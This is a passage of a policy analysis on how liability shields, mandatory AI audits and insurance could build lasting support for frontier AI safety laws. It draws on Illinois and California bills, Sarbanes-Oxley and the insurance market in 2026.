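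A developer loses the protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The private body can also withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards. If the commission finds that a body was negligent, for instance because it ignored violations, it can revoke that body's licence, and every developer the body certified loses its protection at once. Ball wants this collective penalty to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body. He calls it a blunt instrument, and its bluntness could also deter the commission from using it. If one body had certified most of the large developers, revoking its licence over a single company's failure would expose most of the industry to suits, and all of those developers would lobby against it.

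Ball prefers competing private bodies to a single government regulator partly because of who would lobby the regulator. He thinks lobbying by schools, health care, financial services, lawyers and media companies, which all stand to lose business to AI, is a larger danger than the usual worry that AI companies would capture the regulator and bend the rules to suit themselves. A regulator with general powers over frontier systems would give these outside industries one place to press for restrictions. They might ask it, for example, to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with that profession's work. Ball regards such conflicts as political and wants legislatures to settle them openly, so he would deny his commission broad rule-making powers and confine the scheme to physical harm and loss of property.

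This argument leads, awkwardly, to a regulator that would be easier to abolish. A regulator that teachers, doctors and lawyers all found useful would be hard to abolish, because all of them would have a stake in it. Ball's narrow commission may be the better regulator, but it would give them no reason to defend it, and it would have little support beyond the certified developers and the bodies that certify them. Ball concedes that competition among private bodies deals with lobbying only imperfectly.

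### Illinois's SB 3444

SB 3444, the liability bill that divided OpenAI and Anthropic in April 2026, offered much greater legal protection and required much less in return. Senator Bill Cunningham had introduced it in February. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covered "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least a billion dollars of property damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

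A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol before releasing the model, would have been liable for such a harm only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Read literally, the requirement to follow the protocol ended at release, so a developer that stopped its monitoring afterwards could have kept its protection from liability.

Unlike Ball's framework, SB 3444 had no outside certifier. The developer wrote the protocol itself and only had to describe "whether and how" it would use third parties. The shield covered gross negligence and crimes that a model commits on its own, both of which Ball leaves open to suits. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by signing the EU's code of practice or an evaluation agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already done both, so it could probably have received the protection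 without changing anything. The law would have given a developer in that position a stake in keeping it without making anyone safer.

OpenAI told Wired that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. In a statement to CBS News (*Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*), the company repeated its hope that state laws would shape a national one. OpenAI did not mention the shield, the feature most valuable to it, in either explanation.

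Wired was also the first to report that Anthropic opposed the bill, according to Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency laws should not offer a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The company offered to work with Cunningham on a version that paired transparency with accountability, and supported a rival bill with independent audits.

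Anthropic opposed the bill even though it would have qualified for the same shield, which would have saved it money. This is some evidence of sincere concern, but it isn't conclusive. Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic risked little by opposing it. A developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals may also prefer that all of them can be sued.

Legal scholars were harsher. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, so a test of intent or recklessness sets the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, objected that the shield was nearly total and the condition weak. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called SB 3444 a contender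 for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

In May, about a month after OpenAI endorsed the bill, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did "not support the liability safe harbor" in it. She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because of its other provisions. The Illinois General Assembly's record of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), lists three extensions of the committee deadline and no vote. On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, and bills sent back there usually go no further.

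By then Cunningham was leading a package of eight AI bills that included SB 315, according to CBS News' *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reports that OpenAI's support for that bill and its mandatory audits pleasantly surprised even Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode.

The episode suggests that a shield can cause political trouble before it benefits a firm. OpenAI gave up the shield, the most valuable part of the bill, within weeks of the backlash, and Illinois then adopted stricter duties without one. SB 3444 would also have stopped applying once federal law set overlapping requirements, so its beneficiaries would have had good reason to ask Congress for a shield as well.

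### Contracts and tax credits

Public funding is less alarming than immunity. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes rewarding safety to get around the federal government's resistance to AI regulation, most of which it sees as a handicap in competing with China. Senators might vote to invest in American companies even if they would not vote to restrict them.

One proposal is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewards companies for developing treatments for rare diseases. Large drug companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed how they spent it. Arbel thinks AI developers are in a similar position. OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured at the time but, by his account, gave the team 1 or 2 percent.

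Developers could claim the credit for ordinary product work, since scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable. Arbel answers that developers already have every reason to invest in capability, so it would be irrational for them to scheme over a modest subsidy. This reply overlooks the easiest abuse, claiming the credit for safety work the developer would have done anyway. Such claims waste Treasury money, but they help the policy last, because a firm paid for doing nothing new loses all of that money if the credit is repealed.

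Arbel would also give firms that lead on safety a "charter" with priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances and access to government data. He cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War as a sign of how much federal purchasing matters even to a leading developer. The dispute also exposes a weakness in the proposal, because a department can often change suppliers without a vote in Congress. A developer that relies on such contracts therefore has a stake in the goodwill of whichever administration is in office.

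Arbel's most promising idea for building a constituency is a tax credit for customers. Businesses and individuals who bought AI services with a safety certificate would get back part of the price, 10 percent in his illustration. He takes the idea from credits for energy-efficient appliances, which led manufacturers in Korea, Japan and China to redesign products for the American market. If customers spent 10 billion dollars a year on a developer's certified services, the credit would pay them a billion, far more than any shield in the table is worth to A. Customers would see the benefit on their tax returns and lose it if the credit were repealed. Of the designs here, this is the closest to the way Social Security won its defenders. But it would also be by far the most expensive, and Congress looks for expensive items to cut when it needs revenue.

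### What power companies gained from the Clean Air Act

Regulation shields American power companies from some lawsuits, although Congress did not design this protection as a reward. Several states, New York City and three land trusts sued five large power companies, claiming that their carbon dioxide emissions were a public nuisance. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act had displaced such claims under federal common law, which federal judges make case by case. Congress had authorized the Environmental Protection Agency to decide whether and how to limit those emissions, so judges could not decide instead. The Court left open whether the plaintiffs could sue under state law.

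The companies valued the protection enough to argue for it at the Supreme Court, but they did not have to accept an emissions limit to get it. The Court reasoned that the agency's authority to regulate was enough to defeat the suits, even if the agency chose not to use it. A power company could therefore fight every limit the agency proposed and still keep the protection.

Power companies have more to fear from a repeal that denies the EPA's authority to regulate greenhouse gases. In 2025 the EPA moved to withdraw its 2009 finding that these gases endanger the public, arguing in part that the Clean Air Act's vehicle provisions had never authorised it to regulate them on climate grounds. If courts applied similar reasoning to power plants, the 2011 ruling that blocked federal nuisance suits over their emissions would have a weaker basis, and the suits could return. The case supports the view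 that firms value a rule that keeps them out of court. It also shows that such a rule can do little for safety when the protection doesn't depend on the firm's conduct.

### Whether a shield makes developers careless

Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, and legal protection weakens that reason. Suppose developer A could spend $3 million a year on a precaution that the safety standard doesn't require, and that it would cut the yearly chance of the $2 billion disaster from 1.5 to 1 percent, preventing $10 million of expected harm a year. Under ordinary liability, A would save that $10 million in expected damages, so it would buy the precaution. Under immunity, it would save nothing and have no financial reason to buy it. Under the affirmative defence, it would still bear 40 percent of the risk, because a court might find that it had not complied, so it would save $4 million and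 buy the precaution.

Ball doubts that tort law provides this incentive well. He argues that AI will be a foundation for the rest of the economy, much like the telephone network, and that people cannot sue a telephone company over a fraud committed by phone. He adds that juries award very different sums for similar injuries, that only about half of the money reaches victims, and that one bad ruling could stall the American AI industry.

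The telephone comparison is the weakest part of the case. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a telephone company cannot easily block fraudulent calls. Ball himself lists misuse monitoring among tasks for which only developers can take primary responsibility, and he accepts that any sound system must make them bear some of the cost of the harm they enable.

He proposes making immunity conditional on verified conduct. If the certifying body requires the 3-million precaution, A must buy it or lose its protection, so immunity doesn't weaken A's incentive to take that precaution. How well this works depends on the standard. Liability pushes a developer to act on everything it knows about its own models, whereas a certifier can require only what it has thought of and can check. SB 3444 gave up both sources of pressure by removing most liability and letting the developer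 set its own standard.

Ball suggests that the shield could also be capped to cover only harms below some limit, such as 500 million dollars of property damage. Above the limit, developers would get a presumption of reasonable care or no protection at all. SB 3444 did roughly the opposite and protected developers only against the largest disasters. In the example, if the shield stops at 500 million, A still bears the 30 million a year of disaster risk, so it still buys the precaution. But the shield then saves A only 10 million a year, or 5 million after compliance costs, so A won't campaign to keep it.

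Adding the presumption above the limit relieves A of a quarter of the disaster risk, worth 7.5 million a year. This raises A's stake to 12.5 million, just enough for A to fight for the rule. A still bears the other three quarters of the risk, so the precaution saves it 7.5 million a year and is still worth buying. These results depend on assumed percentages, and Ball warns that some developers might not join if a presumption replaced the shield entirely. But the example shows that a partial shield can give a firm a reason to defend a rule without removing its reason to be careful.

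A legislature could also suspend the shield after a serious incident. This adds little pressure to take precautions if the suspension applies only to later harms. Two years without immunity would cost A about $80 million in expected damages, so cutting the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point saves A only $400,000 a year, far less than the price of the precaution. If the suspension also covered the incident that triggered it, A would be liable for the disaster, which would restore the incentive but leave little of the immunity. Either version gives developers a new reason not to report incidents, a serious drawback when regulators learn of most incidents from developers.

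## Auditors and verification bodies

Outside the AI companies, auditors are the most obvious candidates to defend a safety rule. They would lose paid work if a legislature dropped an audit requirement and, unlike developers, bear none of the cost of complying with it.

The political scientists Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons use the term *instrument constituency* for people who organise around a policy tool rather than around the problem it is supposed to solve. They developed the idea by studying emissions trading, in which polluters buy and sell permits to emit. Economists, consultants, think tanks and firms hoping to do business in the new permit markets built and promoted the tool together. Some thought it worked better than the alternatives, and some saw careers in it. Béland and Michael Howlett later added that such groups look for problems to apply their tool to.

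An audit industry could preserve a safety rule in this way, but it could equally preserve audits that make nobody safer, because auditors would earn the same fees.

### What the three laws require

Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three that requires developers to buy an audit. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as a move away from relying on developers' self-reporting.

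The Illinois act lets the developer pick the auditor and does not require the auditor to hold a licence. Audits must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that also covers the Illinois act. In accounting, that phrase refers to a body of rules for checking company accounts, but no comparable rules exist for frontier AI.

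The auditor may see any material reasonably necessary for the work. The lead auditor must sign a report that states whether the developer substantially complied, explains material deviations, assesses internal controls and discloses the auditors' conflicts of interest. The Attorney General and the state's emergency agency can read the whole report, while the public gets a high-level summary on the developer's website.

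Two California laws followed in September 2026. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating *independent verification organisations*, private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants propose their own tests and methods. Developers don't have to hire one of these bodies, but those that do may pay market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each body must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but need not report its findings on particular models.

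AB 1405 regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law must first register with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not check their own work or take on a client in which they have a compromising interest. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest. The audited company receives the report, and the state publishes only details about the auditor.

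| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Any independent third party | Bodies that the state designates | Registered auditors only, from 2029 |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The audited company may do both |
| Standard | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices | The body's own methods, subject to state criteria | Recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist |
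| What the public sees | Summary of findings | Nothing about particular models | The auditor's registration details |

California thus regulates a service that its frontier law, SB 53, does not require anyone to buy. An earlier version of SB 53 required a yearly audit, with the results going to the Attorney General. The Assembly committee's analysis lists three other California bills that dropped an audit requirement found in earlier versions. The requirement was easy to bargain away because no established industry in the state was earning money from such audits.

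### Who the auditors are

Some firms already audit AI. A 2025 committee analysis of AB 1405, reproduced by CalMatters, names Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl, and attributes the field's growth largely to a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools. This is the closest thing to proof that an AI audit rule can create its own industry, but the analysis cites little more than the law and the firms' own websites to support it. Checking a hiring tool for bias is also very different from checking whether a developer could contain a model that attacks other companies' computers.

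Accounting firms are the other likely candidates, and California has made it easy for them to enter. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own rules automatically satisfy AB 1405's requirements on reporting and independence. Registration may be harder for small specialists, because the final act allows the state's Government Operations Agency to recover its reasonable costs through fees. The agency put the cost of an earlier version of the scheme at 5 to 10 million dollars a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If it recovered that much from 50 registered firms, each would pay 100,000 to 200,000 dollars a year. A large accounting firm could easily pay that, but the fee could keep a new specialist out of the market.

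Only a few parties with a visible interest in auditing or verification lobbied for the California bills. The sponsor of SB 813 was Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI. Eticas, which audits algorithms, registered its support, and most of the other supporters were advocacy groups. No accounting firm appeared on the register of 1 July, but amendments the committee proposed that day reserved a seat on a planned state commission for a practising accountant. The analysis of AB 1405 relied on a survey by KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms and a seller of audits, in which 91 percent of business leaders rated regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical use of AI.

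EY, another of the four, belongs to the Business Software Alliance, a trade association that opposed SB 813. But membership is weak evidence of a firm's own view. OpenAI is also a member and in September backed California bills on safety assessments and auditor standards.

The history of SB 813 looks like the work of an instrument constituency. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill began with private bodies that would certify AI models, and certified developers would have had a presumption of reasonable care in court. Later versions dropped the presumption and added a state commission to write safety standards. Amendments of 24 August removed the commission. Only the state-recognized private verifiers survived every version. Similar bodies appear in an Ohio bill and in the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released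 in June 2026. Ordinary bargaining might also explain this history, however, because a bill's author usually gives up whatever draws the most opposition.

### What the work is worth

The size of the auditors' stake is a guess until the first Illinois audits. Suppose five developers each pay 3 million dollars for the yearly Illinois audit, and a fifth of that is profit. Together the auditors make 3 million a year, or 15 million over five years. The 10-million-dollar campaign from the earlier examples, with its 20-point effect, would be worth only 3 million to them, so they wouldn't run it. The campaign would pay off only if each audit cost more than 10 million.

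Even this modest stake justifies small efforts by auditors, such as writing a letter or testifying for an afternoon, and legislators who know little about auditing may rely on what they say. Auditors are therefore most likely to help a rule survive by offering expertise, which is most useful in disputes over details and much less useful when an opponent is spending millions on a repeal.

Auditors may also prefer a replacement for the Illinois law. The federal draft would require large developers to hire a licensed verification body twice a year to judge whether their safety frameworks were adequate and whether they had followed them. If Congress replaced the Illinois audit with this one at the same price per audit, the auditors' profit in the example would double to 6 million a year. Their stake in the Illinois law would then be minus 3 million a year, and they would have reason to lobby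 Congress to override it. Auditors who expected to be refused a federal licence would have reason to oppose the override.

### Auditing without a standard

Trade groups objected in California, as in Illinois, that AI audits have no agreed standard. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and CCIA called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to hold professional certification and face legal consequences for misconduct. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, said in December 2026 that lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure, and suggested drawing on the International Organization for Standardization (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

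The objection is right about Illinois. Without a standard, two competent auditors could examine the same developer and reach different conclusions, and a developer free to choose would learn which one was easier to satisfy. Some supporters of the objection seem reluctant to have the gap filled, at least by a state. In its letter on SB 813, the Business Software Alliance (2026) called the bill's scheme premature and complained that it set few minimum qualifications for verifiers. The alliance also welcomed the amendments that had removed the commission and its task of writing standards.

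The association wants international bodies to write the standards, and points out that one committee has already published more than 20 on AI. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners could not know enough to set standards for medicine, finance and every other field that uses AI. That is a fair criticism of a commission with such a broad remit, but less so of one that covers only frontier models.

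Audit firms have little reason to develop methods before they have customers, as New York's experience suggests, so a legislature that waits for a mature profession may wait indefinitely. If it legislates early, the firms that win the first contracts will train their staff in whatever methods they start with and will want the law to keep accepting those methods.

The association also worries that California's voluntary audits will become mandatory in practice, because courts may treat an audit as relevant evidence and a developer without one might look careless. If that fear is justified, most of the verifiers' customers will hire them because of the risk of lawsuits, and the verifiers will have a stronger interest in keeping developers open to lawsuits than in SB 813 itself.

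### What Sarbanes-Oxley suggests

American accounting firms have had a stake in a similar duty for more than twenty years. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the act requires managers of listed companies to report on their *internal controls*, the checks that keep a company's accounts accurate, and requires an outside auditor to give its own opinion. Large companies began complying in 2004. The work cost far more than regulators had forecast, and much of the money went to the firms that already audited the companies' accounts.

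Smaller companies protested that the cost was out of proportion to their size. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the stock market, repeatedly postponed the outside audit for companies with less than 75 million dollars of publicly held shares. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 exempted them permanently. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the accounting firms, opposed the exemption alongside investor groups. In 2012 Congress exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the Commission exempted most companies with revenue below 100 million dollars.

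The accounting industry is rich and well organised, but in 2010 it was defending income that it had not yet received, which helps explain the poor result. The delay meant that the smallest companies had never had to buy the audit. These companies were numerous but made up a tiny part of the stock market's value. The audit has survived at the biggest companies, where the firms already had large fees, although regulators adopted a lighter auditing standard in 2007.

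The accounting firms weren't solely responsible for that survival, because investors wanted the audit too. The firms may even have needed investors to make the argument, since an auditor who praises audits is easy to dismiss. The case suggests that auditors can help preserve a rule that other people value, but struggle to keep its scope from shrinking when the companies that pay for the audits look sympathetic.

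Opponents have less room to narrow the Illinois audit requirement, because it covers only companies with more than 500 million dollars in revenue, so no small business can complain about the burden. The year between the start of the act and the start of the audits is more worrying. Levi and colleagues point out that it gives developers time to build their compliance programmes, but it also gives opponents time to seek a postponement before any auditor has income to protect. Auditors of frontier AI will also have only a handful of clients, whereas the accounting firms had thousands.

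### Who pays the auditor

Utah legislators are considering mandatory audits. At the panel Keith covered, state representative Doug Fiefia said they were weighing how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. Payment affects both the honesty of the audit and the kind of rule the auditor will defend.

When the client pays, an auditor earns more if the law requires more frequent audits or adds things to check. It earns nothing extra if the law makes the audit harder to pass, and a client that fails may hire another auditor. Suppose an auditor has three clients, each worth $400,000 a year in profit. If failing a client always means losing it, each failure costs the auditor $400,000 a year. Passing a developer that should fail puts the auditor's registration at risk, and with it the full $1.2 million a year. Leniency is therefore more profitable unless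 the chance of being caught and struck off exceeds one in three. That chance could be very low in California, where only the audited company receives the report. It is higher in Illinois because the Attorney General can read the report.

An auditor paid by its clients has a stake in frequent and detailed rules, which may not be strict. It would be willing to lobby for a longer checklist.

A pooled levy would remove the client's control over the auditor, because the state would charge every developer, choose the auditor and pay a fixed fee. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic, which would be among those paying, suggested government money or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a similar levy on listed companies already funds the board that inspects auditors. SB 315 requires large developers to pay fees, according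 to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), but these do not fund auditors.

The best evidence for having auditors chosen and paid independently of the companies they audit comes from a two-year pollution control experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit whatever the true level. In the experiment, some factories were randomly assigned auditors paid from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution. Because payment and repeat inspections changed together, the whole effect can't be attributed to the central pool. Emissions can also be re-measured against a numerical limit,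 which frontier AI mostly lacks.

An auditor paid a fixed fee loses nothing by failing a developer, so it no longer has a reason to resist strict rules. It has no reason to want them either, and it profits by spending as little as possible on each audit, which is why the repeat inspections matter. Its stake is in the levy and the number of audits the levy funds. A levy also needs an agency to collect the money and assign the work, and Fiefia said that Utah lawmakers wanted to avoid expanding government.

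An insurer could also pay the auditor, to help it decide whether to cover a developer and at what price. The insurer would want to know about the risks, because it pays for the accidents an audit misses, and it would soon drop an auditor who flattered developers. But it has little financial reason to care about losses above the policy limit. If a policy pays out at most 500 million dollars, the insurer loses the same amount in a 2-billion-dollar disaster as in a 500-million-dollar one, and would not pay extra to tell them apart. An auditor paid this way has a stake in strictness, at least about the losses the policy covers. But its income depends on developers buying insurance, so it has a stake in keeping a safety law only if the law requires them to buy it. Otherwise, the auditor would keep its work after repeal.

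## Insurers

An insurer has a stake in a safety rule only if it has sold cover for the harm in question, the rule makes claims smaller or easier to predict, and it can keep some of the saving despite competition. Under those conditions, insurers look like better defenders of strict rules than auditors, because an insurer loses money when a developer's precautions fail, while an auditor usually earns the same fee either way.

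### Who keeps the saving

Suppose an insurer covers a group of AI developers for 80 million dollars a year in premiums. It expects to pay 60 million in claims and 10 million in expenses, which leaves a profit of 10 million. A new safety rule then cuts expected claims by 15 million. Until the policies are renewed, the insurer keeps the whole saving and its profit rises to 25 million. At renewal, rival insurers that also expect lower claims offer the same cover for 65 million. The insurer has to match them, and its profit falls back to 10 million.

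Repeal would reverse this, raising claims by 15 million until the insurer could raise its prices. With one-year policies, the insurer's stake is at most 15 million. The campaign from the earlier examples costs 10 million but is worth only 3 million to the insurer, so it would not pay for it. If the insurer had no competitors and the law required its clients to keep buying, it could hold its price and keep the 15 million every year, unless a regulator made it charge less. Its stake over five years would then be 75 million, and the campaign would be worth 15 million to it, so it would pay to fight repeal.

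Competition also weakens an insurer's reason to make its clients safer. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that once an insurer has paid to improve a client's safety, a rival can offer that client a lower price. Cristian Trout is a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, which did not fund this work.

Insurers have gone to court to defend a safety rule. In 1981 the federal road-safety agency withdrew a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. State Farm, the largest American car insurer, sued along with a trade association of insurers, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not justified the withdrawal. State Farm pays for injuries that its customers cause to people in other cars, so it gained from airbags in cars it didn't insure. Discounts to its own customers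 could not have put airbags in those cars. State Farm is also a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its policyholders, so any savings it passed on as lower premiums still went to its owners.

An insurer that excludes AI from its policies pays no AI claims, so it has no stake in safety rules that would reduce them. Excluding AI is also cheaper than campaigning for stricter rules. An insurer worried about AI claims can add a paragraph to its contracts at the next renewal, whereas a campaign costs millions and may fail.

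### Whether insurers make anyone safer

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the best-known case that insurers regulate well. They argue that private insurers sometimes set safety standards better than government because they have better information. The usual worry about insurance is *moral hazard*, the tendency of insured people to take less care. In a condensed version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, they answer that insurers turn a vague threat of lawsuits into a price for each precaution. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect landfills, and car insurers often take 20 percent off the premium of owners who fit a tracking device. The device also deters thieves from stealing other cars, which doesn't benefit its owner but saves money for a company that insures many cars.

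Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draw on more than twenty years of cyber insurance to argue that insurers may do little to make AI safer. Cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed how well clients had set up their defences. They mostly based premiums on revenue or industry, so a client that improved its security saw little change in its premium. Insurers that wanted closer checks risked losing customers to competitors. After a breach, the lawyers whom insurers supplied sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, because a plaintiff might use the record. This lowered the insurer's costs without making another breach less likely.

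Trout's reply, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), accepts much of this, but Trout thinks cyber insurers have improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously and agree on requiring certain controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making that control standard. Trout adds that even crude pricing by size raises a company's premiums as it deploys more AI, which should slow the riskiest expansion.

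In the pollution research that Trout reviews, insurance against small, frequent spills sometimes seems to have made firms less careful, while insurance against catastrophes, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, seems to have made them more careful. This is encouraging for frontier AI, where the worry is mostly about catastrophes. However, nobody can yet inspect a frontier model as confidently as engineers can inspect a storage tank.

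Both sides favour the disclosure duties in California's SB 53. Schwarcz and Wolff want incident reports because insurers cannot price harms they never hear about, and Trout calls the act a step in the right direction because it makes damaging facts harder to hide. An insurer that covers AI thus has some stake in the reporting rules, though public data helps its competitors just as much. An established insurer with years of private claims records might prefer that newcomers not have public data. Schwarcz and Wolff also blame faith in insurers for a long delay in cyber reporting. Regulators assumed that the private sector would collect the data, and a general duty to report attacks on critical infrastructure is only now being introduced.

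Disclosure laws do little to create demand for insurance, because people buy liability cover only when someone can sue them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, warns that insurance "likely will not work without liability". A broad liability shield like the one Illinois considered in SB 3444 would remove the developer's risk of being sued, and with it the insurer's business.

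### A thousand clients and one model

Insurance works by pooling losses that happen separately. Suppose an insurer has a thousand clients, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing 1 million dollars because the AI they use fails. The insurer expects ten claims, or 10 million dollars. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1 claims,

or about 3 million dollars. Claims would exceed 20 million in fewer than two years in a thousand, so an insurer with 20 million at hand is fairly safe.

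Now suppose all thousand clients use the same model, so a failure affects all of them at once. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, so it must have access to $1 billion at any time.

An insurer must pay investors for the capital it holds against large claims. Suppose it has 1,000 clients, each with an expected loss of 10,000 dollars a year. If investors want 8 percent a year for capital that they might lose, holding 20 million dollars costs 1.6 million a year, and the insurer can charge each client about 11,600 dollars plus expenses. If a single event could cause a billion dollars in losses across all the clients, holding enough to cover it costs 80 million a year and raises the price to 90,000 dollars. Few clients would buy at that price. The insurer can limit its total payout for a single event to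 50 million, but then each client would recover only 5 percent of its loss from such an event.

Insurers would also gain most from rules on developers when losses are linked. Clients cannot repair the models they rent, so inspecting them achieves little, and only the developer can reduce the common risk. If a rule cut the chance of a common failure costing 1 billion from 1 percent to 0.4 percent, expected claims would fall by 6 million a year. The rule could also save far more in capital. European regulators make insurers hold enough to survive all but the worst year in 200, so a failure with a 0.4 percent chance might drop out of the calculation and free most of the billion held against it. The insurer would still go bankrupt if the failure happened, but its annual costs would be much lower. Insurers of the companies that use AI could therefore become a larger constituency for frontier safety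 rules than insurers of the developers, provided that they cover the common failure.

### The market in 2026

Many insurers are moving to stop covering AI risks. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published three exclusions for generative AI. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest removes bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims from a company's general liability policy. Many leading insurers have filed to use the new forms, and Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", according to the National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

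Other policies do not mention AI at all. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers are silent on AI, which may lead to disputed claims. These insurers may have a stake in AI safety without having noticed it. If a large loss alerts them, they will probably exclude AI, as insurers excluded terrorism after the attacks of September 2001 cost them 32.5 billion dollars.

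Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now promise to cover security failures that AI causes, though often with low limits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). A client with 5 million dollars of cover might receive 500,000 dollars for an AI claim. Some policies also exclude failures that affect many customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single loss of 400 million dollars but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake.

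A few specialists insure AI errors directly. The Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers limits of up to 50 million dollars, while specialist insurers put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that these developers would buy billions in cover and could afford it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A developer can still use a small policy to show investors and regulators that an outsider with money at risk has examined its model, because underwriters often base these policies on simulated tests of the model.

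On AI, insurers have mainly asked state regulators for permission to exclude it from cover. Specialist insurers have argued more openly about policy, but more for insurance than for rules. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit Benjamin Franklin with solving Philadelphia's fire crisis through market incentives rather than regulation, and want the same for AI. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist are co-founders of AIUC, so they gain if companies turn to insurers. A safety rule might increase demand for insurance or replace it.

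Some industry officials want the federal government to pay for the worst AI losses. Congress did something similar for terrorism in 2002, when it agreed to share large losses with insurers and required them to offer terrorism cover in return. It has renewed the programme repeatedly with the insurance industry's support. The programme reduces insurers' losses without requiring building owners to take precautions. An AI version could easily win loyal supporters without improving safety, unless Congress made federal payments conditional on developers' conduct.

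### Three ways to bring insurers in

None of the three state laws requires developers to carry insurance. A legislature that wanted to give insurers a stake could require insurance, require proof that developers can pay for the harm they cause, or leave insurance voluntary and encourage insurers to offer discounts for verified safety.

| Design | Premiums | Insurer's reason to monitor | Insurer's stake in the law |
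|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cover | High, because few insurers want the risk and developers cannot decline | Strong if policies are large and must include disasters, otherwise weak | All the income that the requirement creates |
| Proof of financial responsibility | None for a developer that relies on its own assets, high for smaller firms | None where no outsider bears the risk | Small |
| Voluntary cover with discounts | Lower for clients that pass a check | Limited by the fear of losing clients | Small, mainly in the information that the law supplies |

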